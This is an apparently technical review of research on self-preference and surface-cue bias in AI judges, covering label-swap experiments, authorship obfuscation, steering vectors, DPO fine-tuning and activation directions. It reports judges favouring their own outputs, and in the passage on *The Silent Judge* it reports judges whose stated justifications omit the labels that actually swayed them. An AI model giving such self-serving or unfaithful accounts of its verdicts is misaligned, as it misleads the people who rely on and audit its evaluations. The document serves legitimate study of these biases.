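If recognition causes preference, telling a judge who wrote a text must be able to change its verdict. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled with their own name. The labels had no clear effect on the other collection, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either.

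In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten judges gave higher scores to story elements labelled "your own selection". This is stronger evidence because the labels named no model and so couldn't convey a model's reputation. Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with each judge's earlier scores for unlabelled selections. Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the former, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the latter.

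They then repeated the test on 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had edited into a uniform style. Compared with an "other" label, an "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so the label doesn't simply raise every score.

Judges therefore respond to authorship when they are told about it. Pombal and colleagues come closer to testing whether judges work it out for themselves. They asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written each of its own outputs, and split the results by the answer. As before, a ratio above 1 means that a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs more often than those of unrelated models.

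| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The result for code is what the recognition hypothesis predicts. On IFEval the gap is too small to be statistically clear, and on HealthBench the judges showed essentially no favouritism, even towards outputs they recognised. The code result could also arise because some faulty programs look well made, which might lead a judge both to pass them and to claim to have written them. The researchers observed the judges' claims but didn't change them, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

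### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to change recognition by editing the text. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, briefly explaining each answer, and then compared their answers with a rival's. In the 6,669 comparisons where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63.

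The researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Across their five main judges, this reduced recognition and made them more likely to choose the rival's correct answer. Four other judges showed the same pattern. In the table below, the first column of results covers only questions the judge got wrong, while recognition is measured overall.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | Recognised its own answer |
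|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonyms do not seem to have made the explanations worse. Human raters found no difference in quality over 2,500 comparisons, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

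A bigger problem for the recognition hypothesis is that the judges' choices didn't improve in proportion to their loss of recognition. Mistral-Small improved the most, although it could barely recognise its own text beforehand. Mahbub and Feng found a similar mismatch when they restyled computer programs without changing what the programs did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct program 23% of the time before the restyling and 55% after, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. When the correct programs were by Phi-3.5 Mini, Llama's recognition fell from 33% to 20%, but its choices didn't improve. Some of these samples appear to be very small, so no single comparison means much, but together they give little reason to think that recognition caused the judges' bias.

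Swapping synonyms is a behavioural fix that takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. But its effect is weak, since three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Across all questions where exactly one answer was right, it made six of nine judges more accurate but lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 had improved on the questions where its own answer was wrong, so it must have started rejecting some of its own correct answers.

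Although removing a little of the judge's style helps, Mahbub and Feng found that recognition and self-preference both went up when they removed all of the difference in style. They did this by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Their explanation is that, with no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with and then also named that answer as its own. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument.

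To separate the effect of style from that of agreement, they swapped the explanations. The judge's wrong option came with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct option came with one written by the judge. The three larger models shifted towards the correct option, as they would if they favoured their own style, while the two smaller ones shifted away from it. Larger models may also just write more convincing explanations, which would help whichever option they were attached to.

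The paraphrasing result limits what any disguise can achieve, because no rewording will hide which answer agrees with the judge's own.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A judge might also favour its own text because the text is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

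where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Models write by choosing tokens they rate as likely, so their own text tends to have low perplexity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges rate low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators do. On this view, a judge prefers predictable text whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable.

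Familiarity doesn't seem to explain recognition. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the model's choice of which text it had written was almost unrelated to perplexity, with correlations of at most 0.16. In most cases, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity. But perplexity could still affect which text a judge prefers, even if it doesn't affect the judge's answer about who wrote it. Ardoin and colleagues found that perplexity alone separated a model's summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the model could see the article, as a judge normally can.

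The results of the synonym experiment are as consistent with familiarity as with recognition. Mahbub and Feng got the idea from detectors of machine-written text, which rely on small edits raising a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Replacing two words with synonyms could therefore reduce an answer's predictability more for the model that wrote it than for other judges, which would also explain why the other judges reacted less.

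The paraphrasing experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. Putting the rival's answer in the judge's own words should have made it more predictable to the judge and so more favoured, but the judge favoured it less. Familiarity could still explain this result if a judge whose own answer is "C" assigns a low probability to an argument for "D" in any wording. But familiarity would then be hard to distinguish from agreement.

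Pombal and colleagues tried to hold familiarity roughly constant by sorting outputs by their perplexity to the judge. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, so little favouritism remained. On LiveCodeBench it was still 1.48, which suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference on code. For less predictable outputs, the estimates are mostly too uncertain to use.

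Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity on different grounds. Each model chose distinctive story elements, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet when the models judged unlabelled selections, they showed no overall preference for their own. This is weak evidence against familiarity, because the models had not written the sentences they chose from. The researchers suggest that the models may not have recognised their own selections, in which case the result also doesn't test whether recognition leads judges to favour text.

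Their label experiment is better evidence, since familiarity can't explain why the same selection scores higher under a different label. But most judging is done without labels, and a preference can then depend little on whether the judge recognises the text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues on judges that favour AI-written medical answers over human ones. The preference depended more on the length and language of an answer than on whether the judge could tell an AI had written it. Lehr and colleagues note that the original correlation could also arise if a model prefers a certain style and writes in that style itself.

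The small models that researchers have examined therefore encode authorship, or at least machine authorship, and one of them uses it to answer questions about who wrote a text. It is much less clear that judges use it to decide which text is better. Ackerman and Panickssery edited activations, but they measured claims of authorship rather than preference. Mahbub and Feng did measure preference, but only after editing the text. The direct test would delete the authorship direction while a judge compares unlabelled answers, then count the judge's deserved and undeserved votes for itself. Until someone does this, an engineer can't assume that erasing an authorship direction will also remove the bias. *Breaking the Mirror* avoids the problem by building its steering vectors from the judge's biased votes, which doesn't require knowing whether recognition caused them.

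## Steering a judge away from its own answers

Barzdukas and colleagues built their steering vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices between its own one-sentence news summaries and GPT-3.5's. They treated the majority vote of the three outside judges (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which they call gold judges, as the right answer. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers threw out pairs where the order changed the answer. They sorted the remaining votes into three groups:

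- **Undeserved self-votes**: Llama chose its own summary, but the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
- **Deserved self-votes**: Llama and the gold judges both preferred Llama's summary.
- **Agreed rival votes**: Llama and the gold judges both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

A perfect fix would reverse every undeserved self-vote and leave the other votes unchanged. The scheme omits cases where Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary but the gold judges preferred Llama's, so it can't show whether a treatment helps or hurts there.

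The researchers tested Llama in two settings. When authorship was hidden, Llama answered "1" or "2". When authorship was shown, the prompt labelled the two summaries and instructed Llama to consider its "own writing preferences" and answer "Mine" or "Other". Llama might pick its own summary because it is following that instruction. Chae and colleagues found that labels alone can also shift a verdict, so the hidden setting is the cleaner test.

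Human raters agreed with 90.5% of the gold judges' decisions when Llama and the judges both chose the rival's summary, and with 84.7% when both chose Llama's. They agreed with only 43.8% when Llama chose its own summary and the judges chose the rival's. The study counts these last votes as biased, but if the raters had to pick one summary from each pair, they sided with Llama on more than half of them.

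This could undo the benefit of any fix. Out of 100 supposedly undeserved self-votes, the raters would judge about 44 to be wrong. A vector that reverses 97 of the 100 can correct at most those 44, so it must also reverse at least 53 votes that the raters thought were right. The raters may be mistaken, since it is often hard to choose between two one-sentence summaries of the same article. But the labels are least reliable for the supposedly undeserved self-votes, which are the group that defines the bias.

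### Contrastive activation addition

The first kind of vector comes from a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed for behaviours such as refusing requests or flattering the user. It works as follows:

1. Take a multiple-choice question where one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
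2. Give the model the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and record the activations at that letter.
3. Do the same with the letter of the opposite answer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over many questions.

For a set $D$ of questions $p$ with answer letters $c_+$ and $c_-$, the vector at layer $L$ is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \left[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\right]$$

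where $a_L$ stands for the activations at that layer. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for the last letter, so the topic and wording of the question largely cancel out. To steer the model, the researchers add $\alpha v$ to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one should weaken it.

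Steering worked well for some behaviours. On questions about accepting changes and correction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the accepting answer an average probability of 57%. Adding the vector raised this to 83%, and subtracting it lowered it to 45%. For flattery, subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the flattering answer from 63% to 56%, but adding it also lowered it slightly, to 60%. Larger multipliers made the model's writing worse.

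Those experiments measured whether a behaviour became more or less common overall. Steering a judge requires a narrower change, because the judge should vote for its own answer less often only when that answer is worse.

Barzdukas and colleagues adapted the method by averaging Llama's activations over a set $X_+$ of unbiased votes and subtracting the average over a set $X_-$ of biased ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_L(X_+) - \bar{h}_L(X_-)$$

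Here $\bar{h}_L$ is the average activation at layer $L$ after Llama has processed the prompt and its own answer. This version no longer uses matched pairs. The two averages come from different articles, so the vector also includes any other typical difference between the groups, such as how close the two summaries are in quality.

The vote itself can also distort the vector. If the unbiased examples are all agreed rival votes, the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary in both sets, so the main difference is that Llama voted for GPT-3.5 in one and for itself in the other. The vector would then point from "choose mine" towards "choose the other one", and adding it would push Llama towards GPT-3.5's summary whichever was better. Using deserved self-votes instead would remove this difference, because Llama voted for itself in both sets, but the vector would then mostly reflect which summary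 was better.

### Fitting a vector by optimisation

The second kind of vector comes from a method by Dunefsky and Cohan, which searches for a vector that produces the desired answer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The search starts with some vector $h$, adds it to the activations, and repeatedly adjusts it to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(Y_+ \mid X; h) \; - \; \log\left(1 - P(Y_- \mid X; h)\right)$$

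$X$ is the prompt, $Y_+$ is the vote for GPT-3.5's summary, and $Y_-$ is Llama's original vote for its own. If Llama assigns a probability of 90% to voting for its own summary and 10% to voting for GPT-3.5's, the loss is about 4.6. If the vector reverses those probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.2.

Barzdukas and colleagues ran 20 rounds of adjustment at layer 14. They used only the most confident fifth of Llama's undeserved self-votes, so this method needs far fewer examples than the contrastive one.

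In every training example, the right answer was to choose GPT-3.5's summary, so the loss did not penalize a vector for making Llama reject its own summary when that summary was better. A vector that made Llama reject its own summary every time would get an almost perfect score.

### A warning and fine-tuning

The researchers compared the vectors with two treatments that don't involve reading activations. In one, they warned Llama in the prompt that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, and asked it to be aware of this but still choose its own response if that was objectively better.

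The other was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the version that Barzdukas and colleagues used. The usual way to train a model on human preferences had been to fit a separate model that predicts which answers people like, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$):

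$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\right], \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one, both relative to the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model has to stay to the original.

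This judge's two possible answers are "1" and "2". Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the loss falls only to about 0.56 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Barzdukas and colleagues used, so training keeps pushing that probability up.

They fine-tuned Llama on all three groups of votes with authorship hidden, using the gold judges' choice as the preferred answer. This therefore penalised the model for abandoning a correct vote, but the loss used to optimise the vector did not.

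### What each treatment changed

The table gives the share of votes in each group that each treatment reversed, as Barzdukas and colleagues report it.

| Treatment | Undeserved self-votes (higher is better) | Agreed rival votes (lower is better) | Deserved self-votes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
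| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

The last two figures in the row for the warning are more likely to be votes that stayed the same than votes that changed, because the paper also defines stability as the share of correct votes a treatment preserves. If so, the warning changed very little, much as instructions to be neutral barely helped in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues. If the figures are votes that changed, the warning reversed every deserved self-vote and left every undeserved one in place. That is hard to believe, because Llama would have had to tell the two apart perfectly and then change the wrong ones. The row for the optimised vector with authorship shown has a milder version of this pattern, so it's safer to leave both rows out of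 any calculation.

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the undeserved self-votes, about twice as many as fine-tuning. But they also reversed many correct votes. To see how this balances out, assume that Llama makes 100 decisions of each kind:

| Treatment | Undeserved self-votes left | Agreed rival votes lost | Deserved self-votes lost | Total errors | Votes for its own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
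| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 3 | 23 | 87 | 113 | 39 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 3 | 50 | 47 | 100 | 106 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 51 | 8 | 11 | 70 | 148 |

The contrastive vector makes the judge worse, and the optimised vector replaces 100 errors with 100 different ones. Only fine-tuning reduces the total.

The averages in the last column can mislead, because a judge's average can move towards the gold judges' without the judge making fewer errors. In this example, the gold judges prefer Llama's summary 100 times out of 300. The untreated Llama chooses it 200 times. With the optimised vector it chooses it 106 times, but is wrong as often as before. Barzdukas and colleagues report that steering moved Llama's average preference towards the gold judges' average, and present this as a success. By that measure the optimised vector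 would also beat fine-tuning, which leaves 148 self-votes but makes 30 fewer errors than steering.

The ranking depends on the assumption that the three groups are the same size. If only 60 of the 300 decisions are undeserved self-votes and the other two groups have 120 each, the judge makes 60 errors untreated, about 134 with the contrastive vector, about 118 with the optimised vector and about 53 after fine-tuning. If 200 are undeserved self-votes and the other two groups have 50 each, it makes 200 errors untreated, 61 with the contrastive vector, about 55 with the optimised vector and about 112 after fine-tuning. Steering can therefore reduce errors when the judge is wrong most of the time, but few people would want to use such a judge.

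The comparison also favours fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on all the examples in the three groups and mention no separate test set, so some of its success may be memorisation. Fine-tuning used examples of correct votes and the optimised vector did not, so fine-tuning's advantage may come from those examples rather than from changing the weights. A fairer test would fit a vector on all three groups and try both methods on new articles.

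### Why the vectors don't isolate the bias

A steering vector has not isolated the bias if it reverses a judge's deserved votes for its own answers as well as the undeserved ones. With authorship hidden, the contrastive vector reversed 97% of Llama's undeserved votes for its own summaries and 87% of the deserved ones, but only 23% of its votes for GPT-3.5's. The vector mostly pushed Llama towards GPT-3.5's summary, as expected if it encoded Llama's vote.

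The optimised vector reversed about half of Llama's correct votes, whether they were for its own summary or for GPT-3.5's. The steered judge did little better than chance on those decisions, so the vector seems to have damaged Llama's ability to compare summaries. The vector may partly encode a preference for one position, such as "answer 2". Barzdukas and colleagues name order effects as a possible cause of the poor results on correct votes, particularly for the contrastive vectors.

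The specificity measure from Barez and colleagues gives similar results. It divides an edit's effect on the target by its total effect on the target and controls, so an edit that reversed all three groups equally would score 0.33, and one that affected only the target would score 1. With authorship hidden, the contrastive vector scores 0.47, the optimised vector 0.50, and fine-tuning 0.72.

Barzdukas and colleagues call the problem a "countervailing instability" in their workshop abstract, and suggest that self-preference may lie along several directions or have a nonlinear form. That could be true, but it isn't needed to explain their results. Even if the bias lay along a single direction, subtracting self-votes from rival votes would still produce a vector that mixes the bias with the vote.

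An earlier LessWrong post from the same project, *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, had much weaker results. Its vectors came from 155 pairs of examples, each with one vote by Llama for its own summary and one for GPT-3.5's. The researchers did not yet have gold judges, so they did not separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. They collected activations from 320 places in the network and removed directions for surface features such as answering "A" or "B". Adding the best vector, from layer 12, made Llama switch to its own summary in about 85% of the cases where it had chosen GPT-3.5's. Subtracting it reversed only about 26% of Llama's votes for itself.

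The post calls those reversed votes biased judgements, but Llama's summaries probably deserved some of them. Llama preferred its own summary to the one by GPT-3.5 77.5% of the time, and the evidence that this rate was too high came from a general knowledge test on which Llama did slightly worse. The difference between 85% and 26% is also a reason not to assume that a steering vector gives predictable control over self-preference.

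The researchers also planned to steer Llama on unrelated tasks, to see whether the vectors affected anything else, and to delete the vectors' directions from its activations, to see whether Llama normally relied on them. *Breaking the Mirror* reports neither test, and it doesn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same size. It therefore shows that the vectors can change Llama's votes, but not that Llama uses those directions without steering.

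### Choosing better examples

Several of the same researchers later worked on the evaluator quality baseline, which compares a judge's votes for its own losing answers with its votes for other models' losing answers. This comparison raises the possibility that many of the undeserved self-votes were not self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B in other tasks, but not on its news summaries. The third column below is the second divided by the first.

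| Task | Vote share for its own losing answers | Surplus over other models' losing answers (points) | Surplus as a share of the original figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 37.6% | 9.1 | 24% |
| Open-ended instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 | 17% |
| Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 | 7% |
| Coding | 29.6% | 1.0 | 3% |
| General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 | 1% |
| Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 | none |

If news summaries resemble even the top row, about three-quarters of the votes in which Llama seems to favour itself would have gone to another model's bad summary too. A vector fitted on those votes would mostly capture what Llama's activations look like when it misjudges a pair. Roytburg and colleagues warn more generally that current fixes may target noise instead of true self-preference.

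*Breaking the Mirror* partly protects against this by discarding votes that changed with the order of the answers, which removes many pure guesses, and by fitting the optimised vector only on confident votes. But a judge can be consistently and confidently wrong about an answer it didn't write. For example, it might prefer any summary that includes a particular detail.

The control also suggests a better way to build the vector. An engineer could find articles where Llama's summary and another model's summary both lost to GPT-3.5's, then have Llama judge each losing summary against the GPT-3.5 one. The engineer would keep the cases where Llama favoured its own summary but not the other model's, and subtract the activations within each pair. This would cancel out the article and the GPT-3.5 summary, restoring much of the matching in the original contrastive method. Recording the activations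 before Llama answers could keep its vote from dominating the vector again, although those activations may already contain its decision.

The same substitutes would help test the vector afterwards. If it also reversed Llama's votes for other models' bad summaries, it would be correcting errors of judgement in general, which might be useful but would not be evidence of a direction for self-preference.

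### Judging one quality at a time

An engineer can also change how the judge reaches its verdict. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style might sway an overall impression but is less likely to win on all five qualities. The method needs only a new prompt, so it works on closed models, whose activations nobody outside the company can edit.

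To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 questions and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times ($\rho$). They then measured how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own ($\rho^{\text{null}}$):

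$$\beta = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$$

Of the 20 models, eight clearly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Structured judging, tested on four models that favoured themselves, reduced $\beta$ by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3) works out at between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

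The steered judges identified the better answer about as well as before when the two scores were at least 2.5 points apart. That is reassuring, but such pairs are easy to judge, and the check doesn't separately test deserved self-votes, which steering damaged most.

The 31.5% can't be compared directly with the 97% from steering, because it is a fall in the difference between two rates on evenly matched answers, while the 97% is the share of votes reversed in a group chosen for being wrong. The models also differ. Llama-3.1-8B was not among the four because it had a $\beta$ of −0.06, a slight tendency to favour other models' answers. It also chose a given outside answer in both orders in only 8% of comparisons. Either answer in a pair could be the given one, so Llama must have chosen the same answer in both orders only about 16% of the time and followed the order otherwise. Barzdukas and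 colleagues discarded votes that followed the order, so their results describe Llama only when it was consistent.

Other evidence raises doubts about why structured judging works. Pombal and colleagues compared several formats on the instruction-following test IFEval and found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. They also found slightly more when judges checked criteria one at a time rather than all together. Yang and colleagues' method uses direct comparisons and separates the criteria, so it might have been expected to increase self-preference. However, IFEval's criteria are objective, and judging criteria separately may help more when they are subjective.

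Asking a judge to reason before it answers is not a reliable substitute. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased the bias. Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results after applying their control, and several Qwen models favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first.

Pombal and colleagues had more success with a panel of five judges from different model families. Taking the majority verdict reduced self-preference on IFEval without lowering accuracy. Some of the bias remained, and each criterion required five verdicts.

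## Authority, length and other surface cues in AI judges

Self-preference is hard to isolate because nobody can hold both the judge and the answer fixed while changing whether the judge really wrote it. Surface cues such as length, citations and notes about earlier reviewers are easier to study. A researcher can add a note without changing the answer and have the same judge score both versions. If the note is irrelevant, the scores should match.

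Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured biases of this kind from judges' outputs in *Justice or Prejudice?*. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the judges' internal workings in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, and made one of the strongest cases for internal detection. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and social reasoning, and had six models write plain answers. For each of seven kinds of cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer, or 63,000 versions in all. Seven judges then scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 10.

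One question asks where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The plain answer is that moss and trees suggest a forest. One unfavourable version adds that only 19% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality, and another adds that its author is a known extremist. A language model rewrote the answer to vary its length and tone, and one version includes a complaint about "wretched, damp moss".

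Llama-3.1-8B gave the plain answers an average of 5.84. The table shows how much each cue changed that.

| Cue (favourable / unfavourable) | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers liked it / disliked it | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author from a well-regarded / disliked group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations added / marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Slightly longer / shorter | +0.16 | −0.60 |
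| Carefully revised / unreviewed AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4 / by GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Scholarly / emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Even praise from reviewers lowered the score. All seven judges gave lower scores in response to unfavourable cues, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). The effect also varied by subject, with the extremist note lowering scores by 2.03 points on questions about social stereotypes but 0.55 on school maths.

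It is debatable whether all of this is bias. Human raters compared plain and cued versions for six of the seven cues and found them about equally good. But the raters saw both versions together and could tell that the answer had barely changed, while the judge saw only one version. A reader who can't check an answer might reasonably give some weight to the fact that most reviewers disliked it. The judges may have been in that position, because the prompts that Xu and colleagues print have a slot for the answer but none for the question. The extremist note is a clearer case of bias, because an author's politics have no bearing on whether an answer about where moss grows is correct.

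AI judges rarely mention the surface cues that influence their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, two models favoured answers labelled "new" over answers labelled "old", and answers attributed to experts over those attributed to language models. Their justifications cited the content of the answers and almost never mentioned the labels.

### Finding a direction for each cue

Xu and colleagues examined the activations of three judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each cue, they:

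1. Ran the judge on the plain and cued versions and recorded the activations at every layer, at the last token before the score.
2. Kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction.
3. Subtracted the plain activation from the cued one: $\Delta h = h(x_{\text{cued}}) - h(x_{\text{plain}})$.
4. Summarised these differences as a single direction in three ways: their average, their geometric median (which outliers affect less), and the axis along which they vary most.
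5. Fitted three linear classifiers to separate plain activations from the cued ones that lay furthest from them, and took the direction that each classifier used.

A direction is less likely to be a quirk of one method if very different methods find it. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The three summaries agreed closely with one another, as did the three classifiers, with cosines of at least 0.91. Between the two groups, the cosine was only 0.55 to 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 to 57 degrees.

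That is far more agreement than chance would produce in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but the differences don't share a single direction. This fits the researchers' own analysis, in which the largest axis accounts for 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences and the largest five together account for 83% to 89%.

### Adding the direction to plain answers

Xu and colleagues tested whether a direction affects scores by adding it to the activations for plain answers, the same kind of edit used in the steering experiments on self-preference. They used the greatest strength at which at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the answers kept their ranking at least as well as they did under the written cue.

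The effect was measured with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. If every score falls by two points, the distance is 2. The steering results are all for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked it | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
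| Disliked author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shorter text | 0.61 | 1.46 | – | 0.19 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Carefully revised | 0.38 | 0.85 | – | 0.14 |

The fitted directions moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did, because they were found by searching for the strongest permissible edit. The experiment therefore measures how far an edit along a direction can move scores, not how much of a cue's ordinary effect depends on that direction.

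The last column is the control for general damage, which may push scores more in one direction than the other. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), random edits of the same size as the real ones lowered the judge's output in all 20 tests across different tasks. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events, found that a random direction made those events 7 to 8 percentage points rarer at the two highest strengths. A cue direction that lowers scores could be causing the same kind of general damage.

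Xu and colleagues rule this out fairly convincingly. They drew five random directions for each cue and applied them at the same layer and strength as the fitted direction. The fitted directions had 6 to 11 times the average effect of the random ones, and even the most effective random direction had less than a third of the fitted one's effect. The abstract describes the random effects as "an order of magnitude smaller", which is accurate for the reviewer note but overstates the difference for most of the other cues.

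### Why beating a random direction is a low bar

In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any given direction is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a random edit barely affects whatever the score depends on. Nearly any direction that researchers build from changes in scores should beat a random one, even if it has little to do with bias.

Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others, so an edit that ignores this may be unlike anything that normally occurs in the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed building the comparison edits from mixtures of real activations instead. But a control can also be too similar to the direction it is meant to test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built controls in the same way as the real direction but with randomised signs, and about a quarter of them had a cosine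 above 0.5 with it. The only controls that beat the real direction's average effect did so because they were nearly the same direction, with cosines above 0.8.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three controls together: random directions of equal size, directions fitted after shuffling the labels, and directions matched on how much they disturbed unrelated outputs. Across four models and seven behaviours, the properly fitted directions did substantially better than all three. Some of the properly fitted directions still damaged abilities not covered by the tests used to choose the steering strength.

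Xu and colleagues recognised that random directions are a weak control, so they also swapped in the direction for a different cue. The swapped directions had about 40% to 45% of the original effect, so each direction seems to be partly specific to its cue and partly shared across cues. The result for citations is weaker than it looks, because the 1.62 comes from a classifier's direction, while the swapped directions came from the method that finds the axis of greatest variation. That method's own direction for citations moved scores by only 0.84, not much more than the 0.71 from the swapped ones.

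### A direction for bias or for low scores

The shared part of the directions could simply represent "give a lower score". Xu and colleagues fitted their directions only on pairs where the score changed by at least two points, so every unfavourable pair differed in score as well as cue. They argue that a cue that doesn't change the score leaves no bias to explain. That's a reasonable way to choose which cases to study, but it means the directions include the score change itself, much as the steering vectors for self-preference included Llama's votes.

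Recording activations just before a lettered answer makes a direction more likely to track the letter than the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, recorded activations at that point to build directions from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers lettered A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters. In all five reassignments, the direction favoured the target answer's original letter over its new one. The effect appeared mainly in later layers, and directions for moral judgements of everyday actions instead followed the meaning more than the letter.

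Xu and colleagues also recorded activations just before the answer, and their strongest edits were all in the last two of Llama's 32 layers. Those edits may partly work by making the judge more likely to write "3" than "6". Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best score, would test this. Editing along a bias direction should then raise the number, while editing along a direction for small numbers would still lower it. Another useful control would be to fit a direction on plain answers with high and low scores. If adding that direction worked as well as adding a cue's own direction, there would be little reason to call the cue's direction a bias direction.

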